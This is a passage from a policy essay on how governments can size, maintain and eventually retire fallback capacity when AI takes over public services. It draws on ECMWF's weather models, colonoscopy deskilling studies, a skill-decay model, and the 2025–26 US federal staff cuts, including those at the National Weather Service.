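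The two approaches also work well together. Bloom used thousands of futures to find out when the river's management would fail, then imagined a planner who gave a 50% chance to declining supply, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to everything else. As the river dried up, Bloom updated these beliefs with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The decline was in fact severe, but by 2040 the planner had ruled out the milder futures and still wasn't certain of this. Evidence about AI could be just as slow to settle an argument, which is a reason to choose triggers that don't require certainty.

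### What RAND recommends for AI

RAND also published the review of forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Sarma and colleagues. They want officials to prepare for a range of arrival dates, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives. Staff who can test AI, ways of tracking its progress, and forums where countries can coordinate should be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it comes soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. Sarma and colleagues don't rule out such policies, but they want officials to state their assumption about timing and review it as evidence comes in.

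They would also use different evidence for different decisions. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do and assume the earlier plausible arrival dates, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured job losses, but the systems that deliver it should be built earlier because they take years to set up.

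Their advice on triggers is less consistent. They recommend concrete ones, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or taking over more than half of AI research. But they also doubt that "trip wires" should set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these. They conclude that nobody can specify the right thresholds and responses far enough ahead. But policy might equally have changed so little because nobody had promised to act. If ministers can postpone the review that would reopen a service, its former users have little protection.

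The review uses the language of robust decision making much more than its methods. RAND's analysts tested water plans for the Colorado River against 23,508 simulated futures. Sarma and colleagues describe their review as a synthesis of published research, and when they call an investment robust, they support the claim with verbal argument rather than by simulating futures or calculating regrets. They suggest scenario modelling and assumption-based planning, a technique for finding the weak assumptions in a plan, as ways to improve later forecasting.

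Their choice of futures matters too. They largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue, and they don't work out in detail what would happen if AI stagnated. Stagnation is one of the most important futures for somebody deciding whether to close an old institution, because the fallback might have to work for decades. They also accept that many of their preparations might not be ready in time if AGI came within one to four years. They haven't shown that their main recommendation would hold in the futures where it is most likely to fail, but it is probably still right, because a government that buys AI will need people who can test it even if progress stops.

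Other writers on AI have also recommended the method without using it to test a particular policy. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes it as a remedy for safety plans that assume prevention will succeed. Under this proposal, a public authority would publish a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also have to put up money that they would lose if they failed to act.

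The companies and agencies wouldn't have to agree on how likely any scenario was. A hospital that expected AI to fail and a software company that expected it to succeed could both describe what they would do during a failure, and the authority could check whether each was relying on the other. Mengesha acknowledges that companies may resist, because firm commitments limit their freedom and useful plans cost money to keep up to date.

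A ministry could apply robust decision making to one of its services with far less work than was needed for the Colorado River. The service example has only about ten figures, and an ordinary laptop could test thousands of combinations of arrival dates, adoption delays, rebuilding costs and losses to the public. Finding realistic figures would be harder, especially for the chance that a core would still work after five years of not being needed.

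## Setting the size of a fallback and keeping it usable

A reserve core that nobody has needed for five years may have lost its best staff, or kept them while their skills faded. The risk depends on the form of the fallback, its size, and what its staff do while they wait.

### Four forms of fallback

Running the old system in parallel with the new one is the safest and most expensive fallback. A reserve core costs less but needs time to grow. A government can also close a facility but maintain its equipment and records, or keep only the legal power to restart the service. The table compares these options for the service that costs $100 million a year. The costs of the core and the rebuild times after closure come from the earlier example, and the other entries are rough judgements.

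| Form | Yearly cost, in millions | Time to full service | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new systems in parallel | $100, plus the cost of the AI | Hours or days | Staff come to lean on the AI, or both systems need the same data |
| Reserve core | $15 | Two years | Experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them |
| Closed facility kept in repair | $2 to $5 | Three years or more if staff need training | The equipment works but nobody knows how to use it |
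| Legal power with no staff | Almost nothing | About four years | A minister can order a restart but has nobody to carry it out |

Running the fallback in parallel suits work where a failure gives only hours of warning, such as storm forecasting. Keeping a closed facility makes sense when the equipment would take longer to replace than the people, but somebody has to keep practicing there. The US kept its Fogbank pilot plant but let the practice work there lapse.

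A legal power may be enough if the government can hire ordinary staff quickly and already has the computers. But even an operating service can struggle to expand. US unemployment insurance had a law and staff when Covid-19 arrived. Dynan and colleagues suggest upgrading its systems so it can handle more people next time, with fewer errors and less fraud.

To set the size of a core, start from the warning time and work backwards. Suppose a benefits office would need 270 caseworkers if its AI failed. Each experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, and recruits can handle cases after a year but aren't yet ready to teach. After T years, a core of c caseworkers has grown to:

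Staff = c × (1 + 2T)

The office needs a core of 30 with four years' warning, 54 with two years' and 90 with one year's. With no warning it needs all 270, which amounts to parallel running. The number of teachers determines the core's size, so filling it with the cheapest staff would be poor value.

### ECMWF's two forecasting systems

Since 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run an AI system trained on past weather records alongside its older physics-based system. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI did better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The centre had refined the AI with its member countries for some months beforehand. It kept the physics system running, whereas the US weather service was losing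 staff that year.

The first version made one forecast at a time. On 1 July 2025 the centre added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of weather that might follow. This version is more than ten times as fast as the physics system. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) reports that the AI's errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics system. For rain and snow the improvement is about 10%, which extends useful forecasts by half a day to a day.

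The physics model is still better in ways that matter in an emergency. The AI is better at predicting a tropical cyclone's path but usually worse at predicting its strength, which it tends to underestimate. A town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know both. The physics model also uses a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart rather than the AI's 31 km. At the July launch, ECMWF (2025) called the physics model "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. The centre is now building an AI model that includes the oceans, land, waves and sea ice, so part of this advantage may not last.

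The evidence on wind conflicts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two systems' forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground at 9,246 weather stations. The physics forecasts were better at every lead time from one to fifteen days, by about 4% on a score for the whole set of forecasts and about 3% on the average error of the median forecast. But ECMWF's technical advisory committee had concluded in October 2025 that the AI forecasts of wind at this height were better, especially over Europe.

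Both results could be right. The committee found that the AI gained most over flat country, and Kocsis and Baran suggest that the AI's coarser grid may explain part of its disadvantage at individual stations. Their test covered only 79 days in one autumn. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so neither result shows which one forecasts wind better now.

Kocsis and Baran then corrected both sets of forecasts statistically, using each system's errors over the previous 60 days. After that, the physics system had a clear lead mainly in the first few days. Both systems had done worse than a simple baseline built from each station's 50 most recent readings, but the correction let them beat it for up to eleven days. The correction therefore mattered more than the choice of model, and it required data from the weather stations.

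The AI also depends on the physics system for its starting data. Every six hours, ECMWF uses the physics system to combine a recent short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Both systems forecast from this estimate. If the centre switched off the whole physics system, it would have to find another way to produce the AI's starting data.

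*A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS* (2026), a technical memo from the centre, reports that leaving out one kind of observation at a time made both the AI's and the physics-based system's forecasts significantly worse. The AI's forecasts usually worsened more, and in the tropics the percentage increase in its errors could be twice the physics-based system's. This extra loss was still smaller than the AI's overall advantage, so the result isn't a reason to avoid using the AI, though it is a strong reason not to fund AI by closing weather stations.

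The shared starting data also limits the protection ECMWF gets from running its AI and physics models in parallel. If the AI model developed a fault, forecasters could use the physics model instead, but errors in the starting data would probably make both forecasts wrong.

Florian Pappenberger, the centre's director-general, writes in the newsletter that the aim is "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths" while keeping the forecasts robust. He doesn't describe the physics model as a fallback. Combining strengths is a good reason to keep both models, but it makes the energy saving mostly theoretical. While the physics model runs as before, the AI model increases energy use by about a thousandth instead of cutting it by about 99.9%.

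A weather service with less money could separate the two jobs that the physics system does. It would still have to run the system to produce the starting data, which the AI currently needs. The physics forecasts for the following two weeks are closer to insurance, and the service could consider running fewer of them once the AI can judge the strength of cyclones.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

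Doctors may get worse at a skill they stop using, unlike a weather model, which doesn't degrade when it sits unused. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether doctors who had become used to this help did worse without it.

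Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

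Budzyń and colleagues list many limits of their study. They used past records instead of running an experiment, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The team tested only one AI system, had too few examinations to judge individual doctors, and had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming the AI alone.

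A further reason for caution is that in the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Trials usually show that the AI raises detection, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the AI looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in them had become worse without it.

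A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is quicker than counting those that found an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

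| Share of examinations with a find | Without AI, before using it | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a smaller one.

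The difference in design may also explain the results, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, staff in a fallback would need a few weeks to readjust rather than years of retraining.

But if AI caused the fall in the Polish study, occasional practice may not be enough to preserve skills. Those doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, far more practice than most fallback staff would get, and the fall still happened. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the Polish study was the only direct evidence of clinical skill loss its search had found. Neither trial followed doctors who had stopped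 doing the job altogether, as the staff of a closed service might.

### A model of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict longer-term losses from three assumptions. People learn faster if they already have some skill, they learn only by practising, and they forget what they don't use. In their model:

Rate of change in skill = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

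H is skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people hand to AI. α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. ε is a small number representing people's ability to learn even when they have almost no skill, for instance because training courses and manuals still exist.

People in the model hand over more work as AI becomes better than they are, and copy others who do so. In simulations, skill stays above 0.8 while AI is less than about 80% as capable as an expert. It drops to 0.59 when AI is 85% as capable, and to 0.16 at 90%. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 85% but call it a hypothesis, because no study has observed such a sudden collapse. They measure AI's capability mainly by exam and coding scores, and GPT-4 had passed the threshold on that measure in March 2023. They accept that such scores may overstate how well AI does real work.

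Park and colleagues' remedy is to require people to do some tasks without AI. Setting the requirement at 20% of tasks preserves 92% more skill than having no rule, but this raises skill only from 0.159 to 0.305. They treat 0.5 as the level at which people could cope if the AI failed, and reaching it takes a requirement of 40%.

The equation also shows why no single percentage will suit every service. If a ministry fixes the share of work that staff do themselves, and we ignore the tiny ε, skill settles at H when:

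Share of work done without AI = β / (β + α(1 − H))

If practice builds skill twenty times as fast as disuse erodes it, staff can keep 90% of full skill by doing a third of the work themselves. If practice builds skill only four times as fast, they have to do 71% of the work, and the government might as well run the old service in full.

Nobody has measured the speeds of forgetting and learning well enough to rely on them. To estimate forgetting among endoscopists, Park and colleagues treat the whole Polish fall as twelve weeks of skill loss, though other things may have contributed to it. They estimate the speed of learning from national school mathematics scores and internet use, not from hospital data. The model shows that a small amount of practice may preserve very little skill, but a ministry would need its own test results to find out how much practice its staff need.

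### Staff who leave and budgets that shrink

Even if the staff keep their skills, there may soon be too few of them. If a tenth of the benefits office's core of 54 leave each year and a hiring freeze prevents replacements, about 32 remain after five years. They would need nearly four years to train enough recruits to reach 270, but the office would have only two years' warning.

Replacements may also be hard to find. Junior staff usually learn by doing simple, useful work, and AI may take over that work first. Dynan and colleagues point out that employers already have too little reason to train juniors, who may leave for another firm, and that this problem could get much worse if AI does the juniors' work. They suggest that the government might subsidise or coordinate junior jobs. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, the management scholar Matt Beane describes how tools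 that make senior engineers faster can deprive younger ones of the chance to learn beside them.

A fallback's budget is vulnerable because a fallback that nobody has needed looks like waste. Each year without a failure gives the finance ministry a better argument for cutting it. That argument is partly sound, because a year of good results is evidence that the AI works, though weaker evidence if the year was quiet.

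### How to keep a fallback working

No trial has shown which upkeep plan works best, so the steps below are based on evidence about skills and on the ways fallbacks fail.

1. **Hold drills without AI.** Staff should handle real cases from start to finish, including the decisions. Park and colleagues cite research in which airline pilots kept their manual skills but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over, and the US aviation regulator already recommends more manual flying. A reserve core should also train a few recruits every year, because its main job in an emergency will be to teach.
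2. **Set a minimum staffing level.** The office should state how many people it needs who can teach, as well as how many it needs in total, and replace anyone who leaves within a fixed time. A freeze on hiring elsewhere should not apply to these posts.
3. **Protect the money.** The ministry could put the core in a separate budget for several years and pay for it from the savings on the old service. In the example, the core costs $15 million a year and thorough tests another $10 million, which still leaves $75 million of the original $100 million, before the cost of the AI.
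4. **Name an owner.** One official should publish the results of each drill and have the authority to start hiring if the service needs to expand. The head of the AI project would be a poor choice, and so would the head of the old service, since each has a reason to want a particular result.
5. **Set a date for ending the fallback.** The owner should say in advance what evidence would justify closing it.

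Drills without AI can lead to worse results for patients and claimants if the AI is better than the staff. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% without it, so practicing without AI could leave a patient with a polyp that the doctor would have found with it. For X-rays and benefit claims, staff can decide first and then have the AI check their answer, so they get practice and the patient or claimant still benefits from the AI.

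A small drill can't reliably detect a slight decline in staff performance. Suppose staff used to spot a problem in 30% of files and now spot it in 25%. By the standard formula, an office would need about 1,250 files from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A twenty-file drill can still reveal larger failures, such as computers that no longer work or rules that nobody knows. To detect smaller declines, the office should combine results over several years.

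A fallback that does badly in drills should be repaired or closed. In the example, where the AI has a 63% chance of being sufficient, the core is no longer worth its cost if repeated drills suggest that its chance of working is below about 30% and the ministry won't pay to raise it.

### Triggers that expand a fallback

Dynan and colleagues propose triggers for US economic policy. Congress could pass a law now that would start a form of Trade Adjustment Assistance, with its retraining and wage support, if unemployment stayed above a set level. Another law could start government purchases of company stock if capital owners' share of national income rose above a set level. The public would then own some of the capital whose income was displacing workers' wages.

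The purpose is to avoid a slow response. Officials need time to collect and understand data, and politicians need more time to agree. Dynan and colleagues give the example of the "China shock", when many American factory workers lost their jobs because of competition from Chinese imports. Much of the policy debate took place after the damage was deeply entrenched.

They mention only briefly that a trigger might not work as expected, but their permanent-displacement scenario shows how this could happen. In it, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over thirty years, while the share of adults working or looking for work falls by 4 points. If unemployment started at 4.5% and the trigger were 7%, unemployment would reach only 6.5% and the help would never start, even though millions of people had given up looking for work. With 62% of adults initially in the labour force, the share with a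 job would fall from about 59% to 54%. A trigger based on the share of adults with a job would be more likely to detect this loss, though it would need an adjustment for an ageing population.

An ordinary recession could set off the unemployment trigger even if AI had caused no job losses. For retraining and wage support, this mistake would be fairly harmless, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need help too. Trying to prevent it by counting only jobs lost to AI would probably do more damage. Dynan and colleagues warn that officials would find it very hard to tell those job losses from others.

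The share-buying trigger could come too late. Investors who expect AI to raise profits will bid up share prices long before the profits appear in national statistics, so a government that waited for the statistics might buy after most of the gain had gone to existing owners. Dynan and colleagues also suggest starting modest purchases now, which would reduce this risk but expose the government to losses if AI fell short of expectations. Starting their small version of Trade Adjustment Assistance now is also safer than relying on a trigger alone, because a law that takes effect in an emergency can't supply trained staff by itself.

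Triggers for a single service have to allow for random variation. Suppose auditors check 100 of a benefits AI's decisions each month, and the service starts to expand its core if they find more than five errors. If the AI's true error rate is a steady 3%, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% in any month, and the chance of at least one in a year is 64%. Requiring two bad months in a row cuts the yearly chance to about 7%. But if the true error rate jumped to 8%, this stricter rule would also cut the chance of an alarm within two months from 97% to 67%.

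The office could avoid most of this dilemma by spending little on its first response. One bad month might lead auditors to check 1,000 decisions instead of 100, and a second might allow the owner to hire trainers. Only a confirmed problem would start the full expansion. The auditors must be able to find errors without the AI's help, or a failing AI could make the measured error rate misleadingly low.

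### When to end the fallback

In the service example, closing the core becomes the best plan when the chance that AI suffices passes about 91%. Suppose that chance starts at 63%, and an inadequate AI has a 40% chance of visibly failing each year. After four years without a failure, the chance that the AI suffices rises to 93%, and the government can reasonably close the core. If an inadequate AI had only a 10% chance of visibly failing each year, four years without a failure would raise the chance that the AI suffices to just 72%, and reaching 91% would take about seventeen years.

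A closing date should therefore come with a condition. A benefits office might plan to close its core in 2031 if the AI has by then coped with a sharp rise in claims, either in a real recession or in a realistic test. If it hasn't, the owner should have to publish a reason for each further year of funding. Without that duty, the staff could keep the core going indefinitely by pointing out that a recession might still come.

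The default if nobody decides by the date should depend on which mistake would be worse. Funding for court interpreters should continue because they are slow to replace, but funding for spare typists can stop because they can be replaced quickly. A government that closes a core can still keep the core's records and legal powers at almost no cost, in case it has overestimated the AI.

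## What happened when governments and firms cut capacity in 2025 and 2026

More than 300,000 people left the US federal government in 2025. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pushed for many of the cuts, and someone close to it told Henry Farrell that the cuts didn't matter because AGI was coming. The date this person gave for AGI has now arrived, so we can check the prediction. Companies have also cut jobs because of AI, and some have since hired people again.

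### "AGI by late 2026"

*Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* recounts a conversation from before DOGE had properly started work. Farrell slightly paraphrases the reply as "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026."

This is one remark from someone with no formal post at DOGE, so it can't show why the people in charge made the cuts. Farrell also cites a WIRED article on DOGE's ambition to put as much government information as possible into one large AI model, but officials could want such a model without expecting AGI.

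Farrell thinks that cuts like these follow naturally from a belief that AGI is near, since nobody would need a large agency to fund scientists if a data centre could hold a nation's worth of geniuses. That is doubtful, because the sooner a government expects AGI, the less it loses by keeping its staff until then. If AGI had been certain to come by late 2026, keeping the staff from early 2025 would have wasted less than two years of salaries, and the government could have dismissed them once the replacement was working.

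People who see staff as an obstacle have more reason to cut quickly. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell describes the view that AI would overcome both ordinary bureaucratic inertia and resistance from a "deep state". But he writes that speculation about AGI was only one of many overlapping causes, and that he would be startled to find Russell Vought, the White House budget director, reading manifestos about technology.

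The other motives are easier to document. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that Donald Trump had pledged to shrink federal agencies because he thought they were bloated. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, defended the cuts in *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real*, a post that doesn't mention AI. OPM said the aims were to stop spending that the law doesn't require and that adds no value, to focus on core priorities, and to spend efficiently.

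Fortune (2025) links the cuts at the weather service to a decade-long Republican effort to dismantle and privatise much of the work of its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). If a government cuts a service because it thinks the state shouldn't provide it, the decision doesn't depend on AI, so a delay in AI wouldn't prove the government wrong.

### What AI could do and what it was doing

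AI's abilities came closer to the forecast than many experts would have expected. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents could often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI still could not do every kind of mental work, so it had not reached AGI in the strict sense. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were still waiting for a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. But someone using a looser definition could reasonably say that AGI had arrived on time.

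The person's argument also depended on AI doing the work of the people who left, and there is little sign of that. OPM did not mention AI doing this work when it defended the cuts, though it had every reason to. *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from CBPP, reports slower service in several areas, including answers to questions from people who receive Social Security. CBPP is a think tank that opposes the cuts, so its list probably leaves out services that coped well. Still, the slower answers suggest that AI has not replaced the staff who left, because answering routine questions is one of the first jobs anyone would expect a chatbot to take over.

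The National Weather Service's translation project shows how slowly an institution can adopt AI. The service began using AI in 2021 to translate some forecasts and warnings, and now covers five languages. According to Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026), only about a quarter of the service's forecast offices were taking part several years later, and funding was among the obstacles. There was demand for translation, since about 26 million people in the US have limited English, and it is among the office tasks best suited to AI.

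### Who left and who was replaced

About 41% of the people who left the federal government in 2025 did so through the deferred resignation program, which generally put them on paid leave for several months until their jobs ended in September. Government Executive's *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026) reports that the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, tried to count their replacements. It found nearly 20,600 people whom agencies had hired by June 2026 into the same part of the agency and the same occupational category as someone who had left.

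OPM replied that 139,928 people had taken the offer, so even by this count agencies had replaced fewer than 15% of them. It called the other 85% of the reductions "real and lasting". It also objected that one occupational category can contain hundreds of different jobs, so some of the apparent replacements may be doing different work from the people who left.

OPM is probably right that agencies did not reverse most of the cuts. But we can't tell from an empty post what happened to the work. Colleagues, a contractor or an AI may be doing it, or nobody may be. Some of it may not have been worth doing, in which case the government has saved money and needs no fallback for it.

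Agencies often cut staff without first working out the likely effects. Government Executive reports that watchdogs have criticised the tax service, the General Services Administration and the disaster agency FEMA for cutting staff without analysing how public services would suffer. Newhouse (2026), in *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*, adds that FEMA had no strategic plan for how many people it needed. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) named staffing losses among the agency's top management issues for fiscal 2027, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

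OPM excluded jobs in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety from the program, and let agency heads exempt any other job they thought critical. These were sensible safeguards, but the exemptions could protect the right jobs only if agency heads knew which ones were critical.

Allwork.Space reports that administrative staff, customer service representatives and IT managers topped the list of those who left. AI might replace many workers in the first two groups fairly soon, but IT managers would ordinarily do much of the installation, so losing them could slow adoption.

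Scientists will take longer to replace. The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% between 2024 and 2025, more than the 8% fall from 1998 to 2024, according to APS News (2026). At 14 research agencies examined by the journal Science, departures of people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics outnumbered new hires by 11 to 1, for a net loss of 4,224 people.

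The replacements also started at lower grades than the people who had left, about 1.4 grades lower by the Partnership's count and 3.1 lower among the FBI's criminal investigators. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, responds that 44% of federal employees are over 50 and that the government needs young people it can train. He has a point, since an institution that never hires beginners will eventually run out of experts. But beginners learn from experienced colleagues, and the program paid many of them to leave.

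### The National Weather Service

The National Weather Service lost about 564 of its 4,369 employees, or 13%, between January and April 2025, according to Commerce Department figures reported in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). Some forecast offices could no longer stay staffed around the clock. Departures later passed 600 and included experienced forecasters and technicians who maintain the radar network.

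The government began to reverse the cuts within months. In June 2025 NOAA announced about 125 new hires, enough to cover less than a quarter of the losses, according to Scientific American (2025). In late July the National Weather Service received permission to hire 450. But by the end of the year only about 80 people had accepted final offers, according to a CNN article quoted in Balanced Weather's *Updated BalancedWx Special*.

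Harvey (2026) reports in *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* that the service had hired about 274 people by June 2026 but still had more than 300 fewer staff than at the start of 2025. It had hired about 27 people a month since July 2025. At that pace, hiring another 300 would take until about May 2027, roughly two years after most of the staff had left, and the service had permission to hire only about 175 of those 300. It hoped to hire faster, adding 150 people by the end of September.

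Two years is therefore a fairly optimistic rebuild time for a service like the weather service. It never closed, it kept its buildings and legal powers, and it had support from Congress, which rejected many of the cuts the White House wanted. Some of its problems also predate DOGE. In *Acting IG Letter to 11 House Members*, the Commerce Department's inspector general notes that vacancy rates for meteorologists had not improved before 2025, even when funding rose.

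The National Weather Service will take longer to recover its lost experience than its staff numbers. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026) reports that most of the vacancies are entry-level jobs. Craig McLean, a former acting chief scientist at NOAA, puts the loss at 27,000 years of experience. That figure doesn't measure how much worse the forecasts will be, but a new graduate won't know which valley funnels the wind or where a model usually predicts too little rain.

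### Balloons and AI models

Weather services around the world release balloons at the same time twice a day to measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. The US service began cutting launches in March 2025 because it lacked staff (Pillion 2025, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*). Brookings, a think tank, lists suspended launches in Omaha, Albany and elsewhere, and six sites that went from two launches a day to one.

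Most offices have since gone back to two balloon launches a day. But ARLnow reports that more than 25 sites now routinely postpone the morning launch to midday, which can leave forecasters without fresh readings when they most need them. It also cites a NASA analysis in which balloon readings reduced errors in 24-hour forecasts across the Northern Hemisphere more than any single satellite instrument or aircraft data did.

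The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2025) thought the alarm was probably overdone, because losing a few observations over part of one country should have very little effect. Both views could be right, since balloons may be very valuable as a group even if forecasters can usually manage without a few of them, except when the missing balloons would have been upwind of a storm. Mass wanted the service to restore the whole network and then run experiments to find out how many balloons it needs. That is the right order, because the experiments require readings from the whole network.

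In December 2025, more than seven months after the main wave of departures, NOAA introduced three AI forecasting products. One makes a single forecast, another gives a range of outcomes, and a hybrid combines that range with the forecasts of NOAA's older physics-based system. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the second product extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, and in early tests the hybrid consistently beat both the AI and the physics-based system on their own. A NOAA scientist told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026), that the improvement would normally have taken five to ten years.

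A NOAA spokesperson told BBC Science Focus that the agency's AI models are "an addition to our stable of weather models, not a replacement" (*Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, 2026). ECMWF also kept its physics-based system when it adopted AI.

Even excellent AI models would have replaced few of the people who left. The models turn observations into forecasts, but they can't fill a balloon, repair a radar or call a county sheriff. Research by Jeffrey Shrader of Columbia University, cited by BBC Science Focus, found that forecasts compiled by meteorologists are on average 20% more accurate than those taken directly from statistical models. Newer AI may narrow that gap, but the service needs enough meteorologists to test whether it does.

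The cuts may even have delayed the government's adoption of AI forecasting. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) describes federal agencies as slower than US industry to adopt it, while budget cuts depleted NOAA's modelling expertise. Adapting an AI model and checking its forecasts requires the same kind of expertise.

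### The tornadoes that forecasters missed

On 13 April 2026, tornadoes injured three people in eastern Kansas after the weather service had predicted little or no chance of tornadoes that day. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Amo (2026) and other House Democrats presented this as harm from the staff cuts. They wrote that nobody had launched weather balloons upwind of the area beforehand, and that the service issued its tornado watch only 30 minutes before the first tornado touched down.

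Staff cuts may have worsened the National Weather Service's forecasting, but one missed forecast is weak evidence of that. The service also missed tornadoes when it had more staff. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that since fiscal 2011 the service had consistently fallen short of its targets for detecting tornadoes and for warning people early enough.

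Suppose that forecasters normally miss 20 of every 100 tornado outbreaks, and that they miss 25 when some weather balloons aren't launched. The missing launches would then account for five of the 25 misses, but nobody could tell whether a particular missed outbreak in Kansas was one of the five.

The broader evidence is mixed. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025, found that NOAA's global model became less accurate between 2024 and 2025, but he doesn't claim to know whether the balloons were responsible. A spokesperson for the service says the performance of NOAA's models "shows no evidence of degradation". Harvey reports that experts thought the service had forecast the deadly Texas floods of July 2025 accurately. Auditors were later more critical. They confirmed significant vacancies and found that one community received a timely warning while another just downstream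 got dangerously short notice, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*. Vacancies alone are unlikely to explain why towns a few miles apart received such different warnings.

The service could settle part of the argument by taking days when every balloon flew, removing some of the readings and measuring how much worse the forecasts become, as ECMWF has done with its own observations. The Kansas forecast itself cannot be rerun with the missing readings, because nobody took them. The service had not run such a test by June 2026. Gerard calls the cuts "a real-time experiment" that nobody is properly analysing.

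Good luck may also have made the cuts look safer than they are. 2025 was the first year in a decade in which no hurricane made landfall in the continental US. It therefore gave little evidence of how a smaller service would cope with a bad season, and the cuts may have raised the risk considerably without yet doing much visible damage. The cuts also didn't test whether AI can replace forecasters, since nobody at the service had planned for it to do so. But the refilled posts show that the government came to regret at least some of the departures, and that it needed much longer to refill the posts than to empty them.

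### Companies that hired people back

Companies come closer to a direct test, because some cut staff specifically so that AI could do the work. The Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes two well-known reversals. One was at Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had used a chatbot to cut the cost of customer service. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on the chatbot.

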